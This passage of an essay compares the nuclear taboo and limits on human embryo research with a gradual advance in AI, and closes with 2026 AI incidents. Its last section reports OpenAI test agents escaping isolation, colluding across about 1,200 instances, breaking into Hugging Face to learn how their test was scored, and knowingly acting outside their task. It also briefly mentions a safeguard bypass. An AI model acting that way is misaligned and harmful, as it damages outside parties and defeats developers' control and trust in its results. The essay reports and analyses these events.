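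About two weeks after the attacks, 85% of Americans told Gallup that they supported using the bomb on Japanese cities, and 10% said they did not. But Gallup's *Americans' Mindset Hiroshima* points out that Japan had just announced its surrender, so people were probably also expressing relief that the war was over. A Fortune survey in November, which offered more choices, found that 53.5% approved without reservation, according to study notes in Knowt's *American Public Response to the Atomic Bombings of Japan*. Some of the others would have preferred a demonstration first. Early moral critics included the Federal Council of Churches, which called the bombing "morally indefensible", as American Heritage's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?* recounts.

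It is less clear that President Harry Truman knew he was continuing the practice of bombing cities. Wellerstein (2018) argues in *A “purely military” target?* that Truman may not have understood that Hiroshima was a city and not just a military base. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had persuaded him to spare Kyoto by contrasting its civilians with Hiroshima's military role, and Truman may have read too much into the contrast. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he received reports and photographs of the damage and halted further atomic attacks. He told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible". *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (2025) calls the halt his first real decision about atomic weapons.

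Wellerstein's account is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, it changes what Hiroshima shows about normalization. Truman would be an example of Volokh's small change tolerance, and would still have held his old standard when he saw the photographs. Stimson had kept his standard too. In June he told Truman that he did not want the United States to get a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities". In the same conversation, he worried that the air force would leave no intact city on which to demonstrate the new weapon.

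The atomic attacks also differed physically from the raids before them. In the earlier raids, people could hear hundreds of bombers coming and had some chance to reach a shelter or leave the city. Wellerstein explains in *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (2014) that only two or three aircraft approached Hiroshima, and the attack was over almost at once. Because the bomb killed in this different way, people could see it as something new, even though the total number of deaths made it look like a continuation of the earlier bombing.

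### How people came to see nuclear weapons as different

In 1945 nobody could be sure whether atomic bombs would be accepted as ordinary weapons or stigmatized. Tannenwald explains that the war had left precedents for both. The air force expected to use atomic bombs on enemy cities as it had in Japan. But poison gas, which armies had used widely in the First World War, had gone almost unused on the battlefields of the Second, so a weapon could become less acceptable over time. When reports of radiation sickness came out of Japan, the War Department worked to play them down, partly because American officials saw the danger of radiation being compared to poison gas.

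Truman helped set the bomb apart from other weapons. He refused to give the military custody of atomic weapons, placing them under a civilian commission, and did not use them when the Korean War went badly. In 1948 a United Nations commission put atomic, radiological, chemical and biological weapons in a single category, "weapons of mass destruction". The category left out ordinary bombs, though they had also caused mass destruction in Dresden and Tokyo.

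Dwight Eisenhower's administration tried to undo the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. In October 1953 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". That month the government adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". It sent large numbers of small nuclear weapons to Europe, and in 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

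Dulles openly appealed to the moving baseline at a press conference in December 1954. He cited the Allied bombing of German cities as an example of massive destruction without atomic weapons, and argued that atomic weapons merely continued a general trend towards greater destructive power. He was right about the trend. If accepted practice always set the standard for the next step, his campaign should have succeeded, since he had a recent precedent, a popular president and weapons that were getting smaller.

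Instead, a much larger weapon turned opinion against him. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and more than twice as powerful as its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Its crew fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Scientists were also finding strontium-90, a radioactive substance from nuclear tests that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk, so people outside enemy cities were now at risk even in peacetime.

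Protest had begun before the Bikini test. In 1950 about 500 million people signed a communist-led petition to ban the bomb. After 1954 a broader movement of scientists, churches, students and housewives spread through North America, Western Europe and Japan. Protesters sailed into test zones, and the physician Albert Schweitzer warned radio audiences about fallout. Tannenwald argues that the movement led people to see nuclear weapons as something closer to poison than to very large explosives. In the mid-1950s American polls began to show majorities against using nuclear weapons first, well before most leaders took that position.

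Governments without nuclear weapons added to the pressure for a taboo. They had the most to gain from one because they could not threaten to strike back. From 1961, countries in neither Cold War bloc used their growing numbers at the UN to pass resolutions calling the use of nuclear weapons a crime against humanity. The Soviet Union promoted a ban because the United States relied more heavily on nuclear weapons to defend its allies. American officials found Soviet propaganda harder to dismiss when neutral countries and American citizens were making the same demand.

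Dulles admitted in 1957 that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars and that using them would make the United States look as ruthless as Germany had. In 1958 Eisenhower called world opinion more powerful than the new hydrogen bombs, and the nuclear powers suspended their tests. Neither man had changed his mind about the weapons. Tannenwald also allows that luck may have played a part, because she thinks the taboo might have developed very differently or not at all if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

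### Why the size of the bomb did not matter

Schelling had described how salami tactics wear down a limit through small trespasses, and he was impressed that the limit on using nuclear weapons had survived. By the late 1950s, engineers could build nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) asked what could be so terrible about using a few small ones against a fleet or a column of tanks. He answered that people had come to see nuclear weapons as different in kind, so "size was no excuse from the curse".

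This difference was a convention, but an unusually useful one, because there is no intermediate case between nuclear and conventional explosives to argue about. If governments had agreed to forbid only bombs above a certain power, somebody could always have argued for one slightly above it. Schelling found similar lines in the Korean War. American forces did not bomb airfields in China, and Chinese aircraft flying from Manchuria touched their wheels down in North Korea on the way to their targets, to keep up the appearance of a rule.

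The stigma against using nuclear weapons also grew stronger with time. In 1964 President Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used them against another. Schelling took him to mean that each year without nuclear war had added to an investment that even one small use of nuclear weapons could destroy. Because the accepted practice was not to use them, habit protected the standard instead of eroding it.

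People defended the line between nuclear and conventional explosives by rejecting steps that looked harmless in themselves. The neutron bomb, designed to kill with radiation while causing less blast damage, was in some ways less destructive than the weapons already in American arsenals. Opponents feared that this would make it tempting to use and lead "by incremental steps" to larger weapons. In 1978, public protest helped persuade President Carter not to deploy it. Experts also turned against using nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, partly because such projects might get the world used to nuclear explosions. In the 1970s someone proposed generating electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw specialists reject the idea unanimously without bothering to give a reason.

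He thought such a line could be deliberately eroded. In 1954 Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford considered atomic strikes to help the French at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, partly to make the use of atomic bombs internationally acceptable. Later American planners wanted small nuclear warheads that could destroy underground bunkers. Tannenwald warned in 2005 that weapons like these would especially damage the taboo by making nuclear use look like a modest extension of ordinary war.

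### How firm the taboo is

The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that taboo is the right word. He prefers "tradition of non-use", which leaders may follow out of prudence because they fear retaliation or a bad precedent. Tannenwald replies that leaders themselves spoke of a taboo and felt constrained by it even when they disliked it. Schelling's best example for her side is the Soviet Union, which apparently didn't consider using nuclear weapons in Afghanistan, even though it lost the war there and Afghanistan had no nuclear weapons.

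Survey experiments give Sagan more support. In 2015 he and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an invented war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would kill 100,000 civilians but save about 20,000 American soldiers. More than half preferred the strike to a long ground war, and nearly half still did when it would kill two million. Similar experiments that they published with Janina Dill in 2022 found that many people in Britain, France and Israel would also support a nuclear strike if it offered a clear military advantage. A strict taboo would have stopped most of these people from weighing the advantages.

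Answering a survey about an imaginary war is easier than ordering an attack, and respondents hear no protest from allies or churches before they choose. The experiments still suggest that the taboo depends more on leaders, institutions and organised opposition than on revulsion felt by every citizen. If so, the taboo could weaken quickly after a nuclear strike that seemed to work.

American approval of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki has declined slowly. Pew Research Center reports that it had fallen from 85% to 53% by 1990, and CISAC's *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* puts it at 46% in 2015, though the wording of the questions varied. In Pew's 2025 survey, 35% of Americans called the bombings justified, 31% unjustified, and most of the rest were unsure. Most Americans therefore still defended the bombings in the early 1960s, when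 the taboo on future use was largely in place. People can stigmatize a practice without condemning past uses they once accepted, as long as they can treat those uses as exceptions.

### What a gradual advance in AI would supply

The normalization of city bombing delayed the stigma on nuclear weapons by about a decade but did not prevent it. That is strong evidence against the claim that people who have accepted a series of steps can no longer object. But the stigma attached much more to the new weapon than to bombing cities. *American Fire Bombing and Atomic Bombing of Japan in History and Memory* observes that the atomic bomb has overshadowed the firebombing of Japan. American bombers burned cities in Korea a few years later, and no treaty explicitly outlawed the area bombing of cities until 1977. City bombing did develop gradually, and the reaction to it was slower and weaker, which largely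 fits the argument about small steps.

The most important advantage opponents of nuclear weapons had was a recognisable object to oppose. A more capable AI model is made from the same kinds of chips, data and software as the one before it, so it doesn't differ in kind as a nuclear weapon does from a conventional one. Governments could still create a category, as the UN did with weapons of mass destruction, perhaps by forbidding training runs above a certain amount of computing power. But that would be a limit of degree, open to the haggling over size that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons avoided.

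Visible victims are more likely, because gradual progress could leave many people without work, or harm people through fraud, weapons or bad advice. But the public may not notice victims for years. The atomic bombs left nearly 650,000 survivors, whom the Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Presentation Speech 2024* (2024) described as "silenced, neglected and stigmatised". They formed a national organisation only in 1956, after the Bikini test had revived interest in radiation. Harm from AI also tends to come from a particular use, so people may blame the fraudster or the employer instead of the company that built a slightly better model. Superintelligence itself might not harm anyone until it was too late to forbid it.

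An organised movement does not have to wait for a sudden advance, and campaigns to prohibit superintelligence already exist. Each new model gives them an occasion to protest, but not an incident like the irradiation of the Lucky Dragon's crew by a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Some states may also have an interest in a stigma. Countries without leading AI companies, like the non-nuclear states, would share the danger but have little control over it. But many of them also want access to the technology, whereas few countries in the 1950s hoped to benefit from another country's hydrogen bombs.

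The nuclear taboo was also easier to establish because it forbids use but not possession. While it was forming, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads. A similar norm for AI might condemn particular uses while companies kept making more capable systems. People who think that building superintelligence is itself the danger need a stigma on development, and they may not have a decade after the first serious violation to create one.

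## Human embryo research, where one line held and one jump caused outrage

People set limits on human embryo research before anyone had done what the limits forbade, whereas the taboo on nuclear weapons formed only after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. Since 1990 British law has forbidden scientists to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Scientists had also broadly agreed not to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. When the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done so, other scientists condemned him within a day. Less dramatic changes, such as screening embryos or editing them in the laboratory, met much weaker resistance.

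### Why the limit is 14 days

The birth of the first IVF baby in 1978 showed that doctors could create human embryos outside the body, which meant scientists could also experiment on them. An American government board proposed limiting such experiments to an embryo's first 14 days in 1979. Britain set up its own committee in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock.

An embryo develops continuously, so the committee had the same difficulty as anyone who tries to draw a line through AI progress. The *Warnock Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) accepted that no part of the process was biologically more important than another, but set a limit anyway because "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety".

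The Warnock committee had several possible limits to choose from. The British Medical Association favoured 14 days, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists favoured 17, when the nervous system begins to form. People who thought only pain mattered could accept 22 or 23 days, when the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord starts to close, though they suggested taking off a few days to be safe. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) traces the decision to a meeting on 9 November 1983, when the members settled on the primitive streak, a visible band of cells that appears at about 15 days, around when an embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee set the limit just before this, at 14 days, and recommended a licensing system and criminal penalties.

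Parliament adopted the limit in 1990 and removed most of the remaining room for argument. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days, whatever the embryo looks like. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* recalls Warnock's later explanation that "everyone can count up to 14" and that everyone can keep records. The law turned a gradual process into a yes-or-no fact, like whether a lake froze. An inspector can check a laboratory's records to see whether it broke the rule, whereas well-informed people could not agree on when Anthropic had met its threshold for automated research.

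### A rule that nobody could break until 2016

For its first quarter of a century the limit barely restricted scientists, because embryos did not survive in the laboratory for more than about a week, according to *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021). The ethicist Anna Smajdor therefore doubts that it was ever a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she suggests it may have been only a symbol to reassure the public that some things were off limits, when scientists could not do them anyway.

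The rule's first real test came in 2016, when a British team and an American team each grew embryos for nearly two weeks. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that both stopped by day 14 or when the streak formed. The law required the British team to stop, but the American team did so out of respect for an international norm, which is better evidence that the limit had some moral force of its own.

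Scientists soon began asking to grow embryos for longer. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines influence laboratories worldwide, stopped listing the growth of human embryos beyond 14 days as a prohibited activity. Clark and colleagues, who worked on the change, noted that other researchers had kept monkey embryos alive for up to 21 days, so this was probably possible with human embryos too. Most of the group wanted a longer limit because little is known about the third and fourth weeks of development. Others replied that scientists had only just gained access to the second week and should first show the public what the original compromise had achieved. The group asked for a public debate in each country and warned colleagues not to assume that the public would agree.

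Britain's embryo research regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), later recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent ethics body, recommended 30 days. Its members argued that the research could improve IVF and reduce miscarriages. Under their plan, scientists would have to justify a separate time limit for each project, and the HFEA would enforce it. The campaign group Right to Life UK called the plan "extreme and inhumane" in an article published by LifeNews, *UK Scientists Want to Kill Unborn Babies With Beating Hearts* (2026). The limit will remain 14 days unless Parliament changes it.

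This history partly supports the argument about small steps. Thirty days is later than any limit the Warnock Committee gave a date for, including the one for people who cared only about pain. Smajdor points out that scientists started asking for an extension when going past 14 days began to look feasible.

But nobody eroded the limit a day at a time, even though day 15 is hardly different from day 14 and Schelling would have expected people to haggle over a limit of degree like this one. PET, a charity that supports an extension, complains that researchers avoid projects that even approach the limit. The fixed line did not stop standards from changing, but those who want more time have had to argue publicly for a new number, and the Nuffield Council consulted the public before proposing one. The scientists who would benefit can't make the change themselves, whereas AI companies can rewrite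 their own frameworks.

### Embryo models and the definition of an embryo

Scientists can also study later development without breaking the rule, by getting human stem cells to organise themselves into structures that resemble early embryos. These embryo models don't come from fertilisation, so they have no first day to count from, and most laws don't treat them as embryos.

The ISSCR decided in 2021 that the 14-day limit should not apply even to models of the whole embryo. It required special review of such models, told scientists to keep them only as long as necessary for an experiment, and prohibited placing them in a womb. Clark and colleagues regarded the models as a more ethical alternative to real embryos and expected the models to develop past the primitive streak stage within a decade.

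Stem-cell-based embryo models are an improvement if the moral concern is where an embryo came from, but they also let scientists reach the same stage of development in a way the law did not anticipate. In September 2026, biologists were still proposing answers about which of these matters, and Starr (2026) reported on a new ethical framework in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* A law that defined dangerous AI by how developers train it would have the same weakness, because they might produce equally capable systems by another method.

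### Editing embryos in the laboratory

In 2012, scientists developed CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA by cutting it at a chosen place. Editing an adult's blood cells affects only that patient, but editing an embryo can change every cell of the resulting person, including the eggs or sperm, and so affect later generations.

In 2015 Huang Junjiu and his team at Sun Yat-sen University in China became the first to edit human embryos. They tried to correct the gene behind an inherited blood disorder, using abnormal embryos that could not have developed into babies. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) describes a divided response. *Nature* and *Science* both rejected the paper. The head of an American biotechnology company and several colleagues condemned the work in an article titled "Don't edit the human germ line". But the Harvard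 biologist George Daley noted that Huang had kept to the 14-day rule, and the Chinese bioethicist Qiu Renzong defended laboratory editing but opposed using edited embryos to make babies.

That distinction prevailed. At the end of the year, *Nature* named Huang one of its important scientific figures, and within five years other teams had published more than ten papers on editing human embryos. The organisers of an international summit in December 2015 accepted laboratory research. But they called it "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing", as quoted in *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*, until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. The Statement on Superintelligence sets nearly the same two conditions for lifting a ban on building superintelligence.

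In 2017 the American national academies went a little further, suggesting that doctors might one day use edited embryos to prevent certain serious diseases, under strict oversight. *Ethics assessment in research proposals adopting CRISPR technology* calls this a conditional "go ahead". In two years, experts had moved from arguing about whether anyone should edit a discarded embryo to listing the conditions for creating an edited baby.

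### He Jiankui's announcement

On 25 November 2018, He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV. The edit was meant to disable a gene called CCR5, which makes a protein the virus uses to enter cells. A court later revealed that a third edited baby had been born.

More than 100 Chinese scientists and scholars denounced the work a day later, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. Criticism from abroad was almost universal. The timing contributed to the reaction, because the world's experts were about to meet in Hong Kong for a second summit on gene editing. The organisers hastily arranged a session there for He Jiankui to explain himself.

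In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. All three pleaded guilty to practising medicine illegally. In response to the case, China amended its civil and criminal codes to ban implanting edited embryos.

### Jump, broken rule or bad medicine

People could have been outraged by the size of the step, the breach of a known rule, or He Jiankui's treatment of his patients. Later laboratory work helps rule out one version of the first explanation, that people were reacting to a leap in technology.

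| | Technique | Pregnancy? | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, Sun Yat-sen University | CRISPR, in embryos that could not develop | No | Scientists divided |
| 2018, He Jiankui | CRISPR | Yes | Near-universal condemnation and prison |
| 2026, Columbia University | Base editing, a more precise method | No | Some concern, then publication in *Nature* |

He Jiankui used much the same tool as Huang, but he used the embryos to start a pregnancy. The birth of a child is as clear a yes-or-no event as a nuclear explosion. If people were outraged by a jump, it was a jump in what he did with the embryos and had little to do with any advance in technique.

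His medical conduct was also poor. According to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, experts immediately objected that doctors already had ways to stop a father from passing on HIV. *Lessons Learned* adds that he offered the parents IVF, care and allowances worth $40,000, did not explain the technical terms or the alternatives, and did not fully report unintended edits. These failings help explain why hardly anyone defended him. But they can't be the whole explanation, because leading scientists responded by calling for a moratorium on all edited babies, rather than just for better methods.

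The broken rule best explains why people agreed so quickly and widely, because critics did not need to work out from first principles what was wrong with the experiment. The summit had stated its conditions three years earlier, and He Jiankui had plainly met neither. Chinese regulations also already prohibited the clinical use of edited embryos, according to *Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system*. The court found that he and his colleagues had knowingly violated those regulations (*Human genome editing* summarises the judgment).

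The first IVF birth also startled people and caused considerable anxiety, but it broke no agreed rule. Governments responded with committees of inquiry, and IVF became ordinary medicine. The comparison with gene editing is imperfect, because IVF gave an infertile couple a child, whereas editing the twins' CCR5 gene gave them little they needed. Still, it suggests that a jump is more likely to discredit the person who makes it if people have already said it would be wrong.

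### Whether the stigma lasted

Even at the height of the outrage, the organisers of the Hong Kong summit called trials premature but thought it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway toward such trials". In 2021 the ISSCR moved the implanting of edited embryos from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

For several years no company openly pursued edited babies. Then, in the summer of 2025, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that her new company would do this "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". Two other startups, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, had similar ambitions. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that Preventive's advisers include a co-inventor of an advanced form of CRISPR, and that the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase invested in it. Tie's company closed in March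 2026 and she founded another, Origin Genomics. Bootstrap Bio wants to normalize genetic technology, making it "as ubiquitous (and unremarkable) as eyeglasses".

In June 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported the base-editing experiment in the table. The team never intended to start a pregnancy, and many of the edited embryos contained both edited and unedited cells. Alexis Komor, who works on gene editing in California, told Scientific American (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*) that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American universities. She thought the team might have broken it, particularly if other scientists accepted the result. Other scientists largely seem to have accepted it. The study later appeared in *Nature*, according to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair*, and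 the same journal published a base-editing study from the University of Cambridge (2026) that June. Even the biologist Paul Knoepfler, who called for a temporary moratorium on edited babies in response, described Egli's work as exciting (Knoepfler, 2026, *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*). The unwritten agreement gave critics much less to cite than the summit's statement had in 2018.

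The line against pregnancies from edited embryos has held better. A 2020 survey of 96 countries found none that allowed them. In the United States, Congress has for about a decade attached a clause to its spending bills that stops the drug regulator from considering trials of such pregnancies. Some scientists privately favour a more liberal approach but are too timid to say so after what happened to He Jiankui, according to a STAT article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. A practice that people support only in private is still stigmatized to some degree, though support for it may be wider than it looks.

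The stigma has narrowed, however. Most scientific bodies now object that edited babies would be unsafe and premature, and much of that objection will disappear if the technique improves. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who helped organise all three summits, told Undark that the technique was "definitely getting there". The summit's other condition, broad agreement in society, is harder to meet and to measure. In a 2020 survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of editing to treat a serious disease a baby would have at birth. But majorities in 16 of the countries also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

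### Screening, which had no comparable moment

Parents can already influence their children's genes without editing them. In IVF, a clinic can take a few cells from each embryo, test them, and let the parents choose which embryo to implant. Clinics first used such tests to find faulty chromosomes and diseases caused by a single gene. Some companies now add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate an embryo's risk of common diseases, and a few offer predictions of traits such as height or intelligence.

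In 1984 the Warnock Committee discussed embryo testing, which it thought would be impractical for a long time, and proposed no special limit on it. The committee was much more worried about gene replacement, because the public feared "the deliberate creation of human beings with specific characteristics". Parents who choose an embryo by its predicted height are doing a weaker version of what the committee thought people feared, and this practice grew out of testing embryos for abnormalities.

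Screening for many-gene traits has attracted plenty of criticism. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, notes that the screening company Nucleus Genomics was already controversial for its claims. But each new test used the same procedure as the last, and none provoked anything like the reaction of November 2018. This is what we would expect if the argument about small steps is right. People also have a good reason to object less to screening than to editing, since screening only selects among existing embryos and can't introduce a harmful mutation.

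Embryo testing, which developed gradually, may now be helping to advance the stigmatized practice of embryo editing. Nucleus will support the next stage of Egli's research, according to Zimmer (2026). Its chief clinical officer, a co-author of the Columbia study, suggested that editing could let IVF patients use embryos they would otherwise discard. Couples who have already paid for tests might see repairing an embryo as one more service.

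### Where the likeness to AI fails

Embryo research suggests that people can draw a usable line through a continuous process, and that an existing line makes a jump much easier to condemn. But both lines had practical support that AI lacks.

Making an edited baby requires a clinic, embryologists and a woman willing to carry the pregnancy. Doctors need licences, so the Shenzhen court could convict He Jiankui of practising without one even though Chinese criminal law did not yet mention edited embryos. In Britain, scientists need a licence for each embryo research project. By contrast, a company can train a more capable AI model and use it internally without a licence, and neither step is as visible as a birth.

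He Jiankui's experiment also had identifiable patients. People knew the twins as Lulu and Nana, and could ask what their parents had been told and what would happen to the girls as they grew up. When a company finishes training a model, nobody can point to a particular person it has affected, even if the model later harms many people.

Society also lost little by giving up edited babies. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States could benefit, because most couples at risk can avoid passing on a disease by screening their embryos. The 14-day rule took away even less while no embryo survived that long in the lab. AI companies and their customers would lose a great deal if governments stopped development at today's level. They would lose less from a limit set well above what current systems can do, and it would meet less opposition, but the calls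 to extend the 14-day rule suggest that pressure to raise the limit would begin once companies came close to it.

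## Two shocks in 2026 and how long the reaction lasted

The outrage at He Jiankui lasted partly because scientists had agreed beforehand that nobody should do what he did. There was much less prior agreement about AI when the industry had two shocks in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking to release. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Both events were sharp departures from the recent trend. If standards drift as in the earlier arithmetic, people should have got used to both quickly, unless someone turned the reaction into a rule.

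### A model too dangerous to release

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Goldstein writes in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that it had already found thousands, including one that had gone unnoticed in an operating system for 27 years. When the model was announced, 99% of the flaws were still open to attack. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask the model to look for a way into a system overnight and have a working attack by morning.

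Anthropic gave the model only to a few dozen organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix their software before others attacked it. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing. It also published a 244-page account of the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never published such a document for a model it was not selling.

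Goldstein recalled the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's warning of an approaching threshold and wrote, "It appears we have now crossed it." The capability alarmed him, but Anthropic's conduct did not, and he called Project Glasswing a responsible and necessary response. Someone who thought building such a system was shameful would have asked why Anthropic had built it.

Anthropic also did a lot to make the event look like a jump. Hardly anyone outside Project Glasswing could try the model, so the public learned about it mainly from the company's description and its decision to hold the model back. If Anthropic had released Mythos with the usual list of test scores, fewer people might have noticed anything unusual.

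### How steady progress can produce a sudden ability

Mythos can also be seen as simply the next model in a series. It was broadly better than the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6, as people expect of a new model. Anthropic attributed Mythos's strength in cybersecurity to its general skill with code, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find the flaws in it. On this account, nobody set out to build a hacking tool, and the underlying skill had been rising for years.

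Steady growth in a skill can still produce an abrupt change in what people can do with it. To break into a well-defended system, an attacker often has to exploit several flaws in a row. Suppose an attack takes six steps, and a model has the same chance of succeeding at each one. The chance that the whole attack works is then

chance of success = p⁶

where p is the chance of success at one step. At 50% per step, the attack works less than 2% of the time. At 70% it works 12% of the time, and at 90% it works 53% of the time. The two improvements in skill are the same size, but the first adds about ten percentage points to the attacker's chances and the second adds about forty-one.

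Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo had used the same multiplication to explain sudden leaps in models' test scores. Researchers could make those leaps disappear by giving credit for partly correct answers. But an attacker who gets past only five of six defences has still not got in, so the jump is real for the computer's owner. One expert Goldstein interviewed said the main advance on earlier models was this ability to link flaws together with less human help.

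Contests between two sides can produce a similar effect. In the rating system used in chess, a program rated 750 points below a grandmaster has an expected score of about 1% against that player. If the program improves by a steady 50 points a year, its expected score rises to 19% after ten years and 81% after twenty. It goes from usually losing to usually winning in the second decade, though it improves no faster than in the first. Cybersecurity is also a contest, between attackers and defenders, so a steady gain for one side could change who usually wins within a few years.

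The number of possible attackers can also jump. Only experts and people who can hire them can use a model for an attack until no step requires an expert, and then anyone with access can try. Anthropic's untrained engineers apparently no longer needed an expert.

This weakens the premise that each advance only slightly exceeds what people already accept. A slight advance in skill can have consequences well beyond anything seen before, and people may react to those consequences. But blame is harder to assign when the advance is slight. He Jiankui chose to start a pregnancy when other scientists had refused to, whereas Anthropic had trained its next model, as every company in the industry does. People could be frightened by the result without finding an unusual act to condemn.

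### Release, withdrawal and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. A class of model that had seemed too dangerous for the public was now an ordinary product. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a new version for vetted users, but passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic had said in April that wider access would depend on building better safeguards, so the release broke no promise, and the company had reason to think Fable 5 was safer than an unrestricted Mythos.

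Three days later, on the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company decided it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented. The government did not publish its order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

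Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, that it could draw similar abilities out of other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In April the company had presented Mythos as exceptional, but in June it was defending a related model partly by comparing it with what competitors already sold. Anthropic may have been right about the technique, but the comparison shows how quickly an exceptional ability can become accepted.

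Few of the people Kahn quotes thought the model was the problem. Some saw the order as another attempt to punish Anthropic, which the Trump administration had been fighting since February over the military use of its models. Dean Ball, a former adviser to that administration, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to the company or extreme caution about national security, and called the order "simply cartoonish". The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic's marketing, writing that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release," a government will eventually believe you. Ball did suggest that people worried about human extinction might welcome the order because it could slow AI down.

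The department first let Anthropic supply the models to certain trusted partners, then withdrew the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). Anthropic announced that day that it would start restoring access on 1 July (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). The public had been without the models for 19 days.

Accounts differ on why the order ended. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes or assurances persuaded officials. If the safeguards fixed the fault, the order worked as intended, and its end does not show that anyone had grown used to the danger. But the government set no public standard that outsiders could use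 to judge the next model.

One restriction lasted into the autumn. Anthropic still reserved the less restricted versions of the model for vetted organisations, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, while a new public version, Fable 5.1, had been on general sale since 1 September. The April shock had led to separate versions for the public and trusted specialists, but both groups kept getting more capable models.

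### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed an unusually automated attack on its systems. It had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own AI agents, which had escaped from a test of their hacking skills. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers described the incident as the first real case of an AI system acting outside its developer's control, which researchers had long feared. The immediate damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customers' datasets.

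OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days at its offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. Their recorded reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in to help the others.

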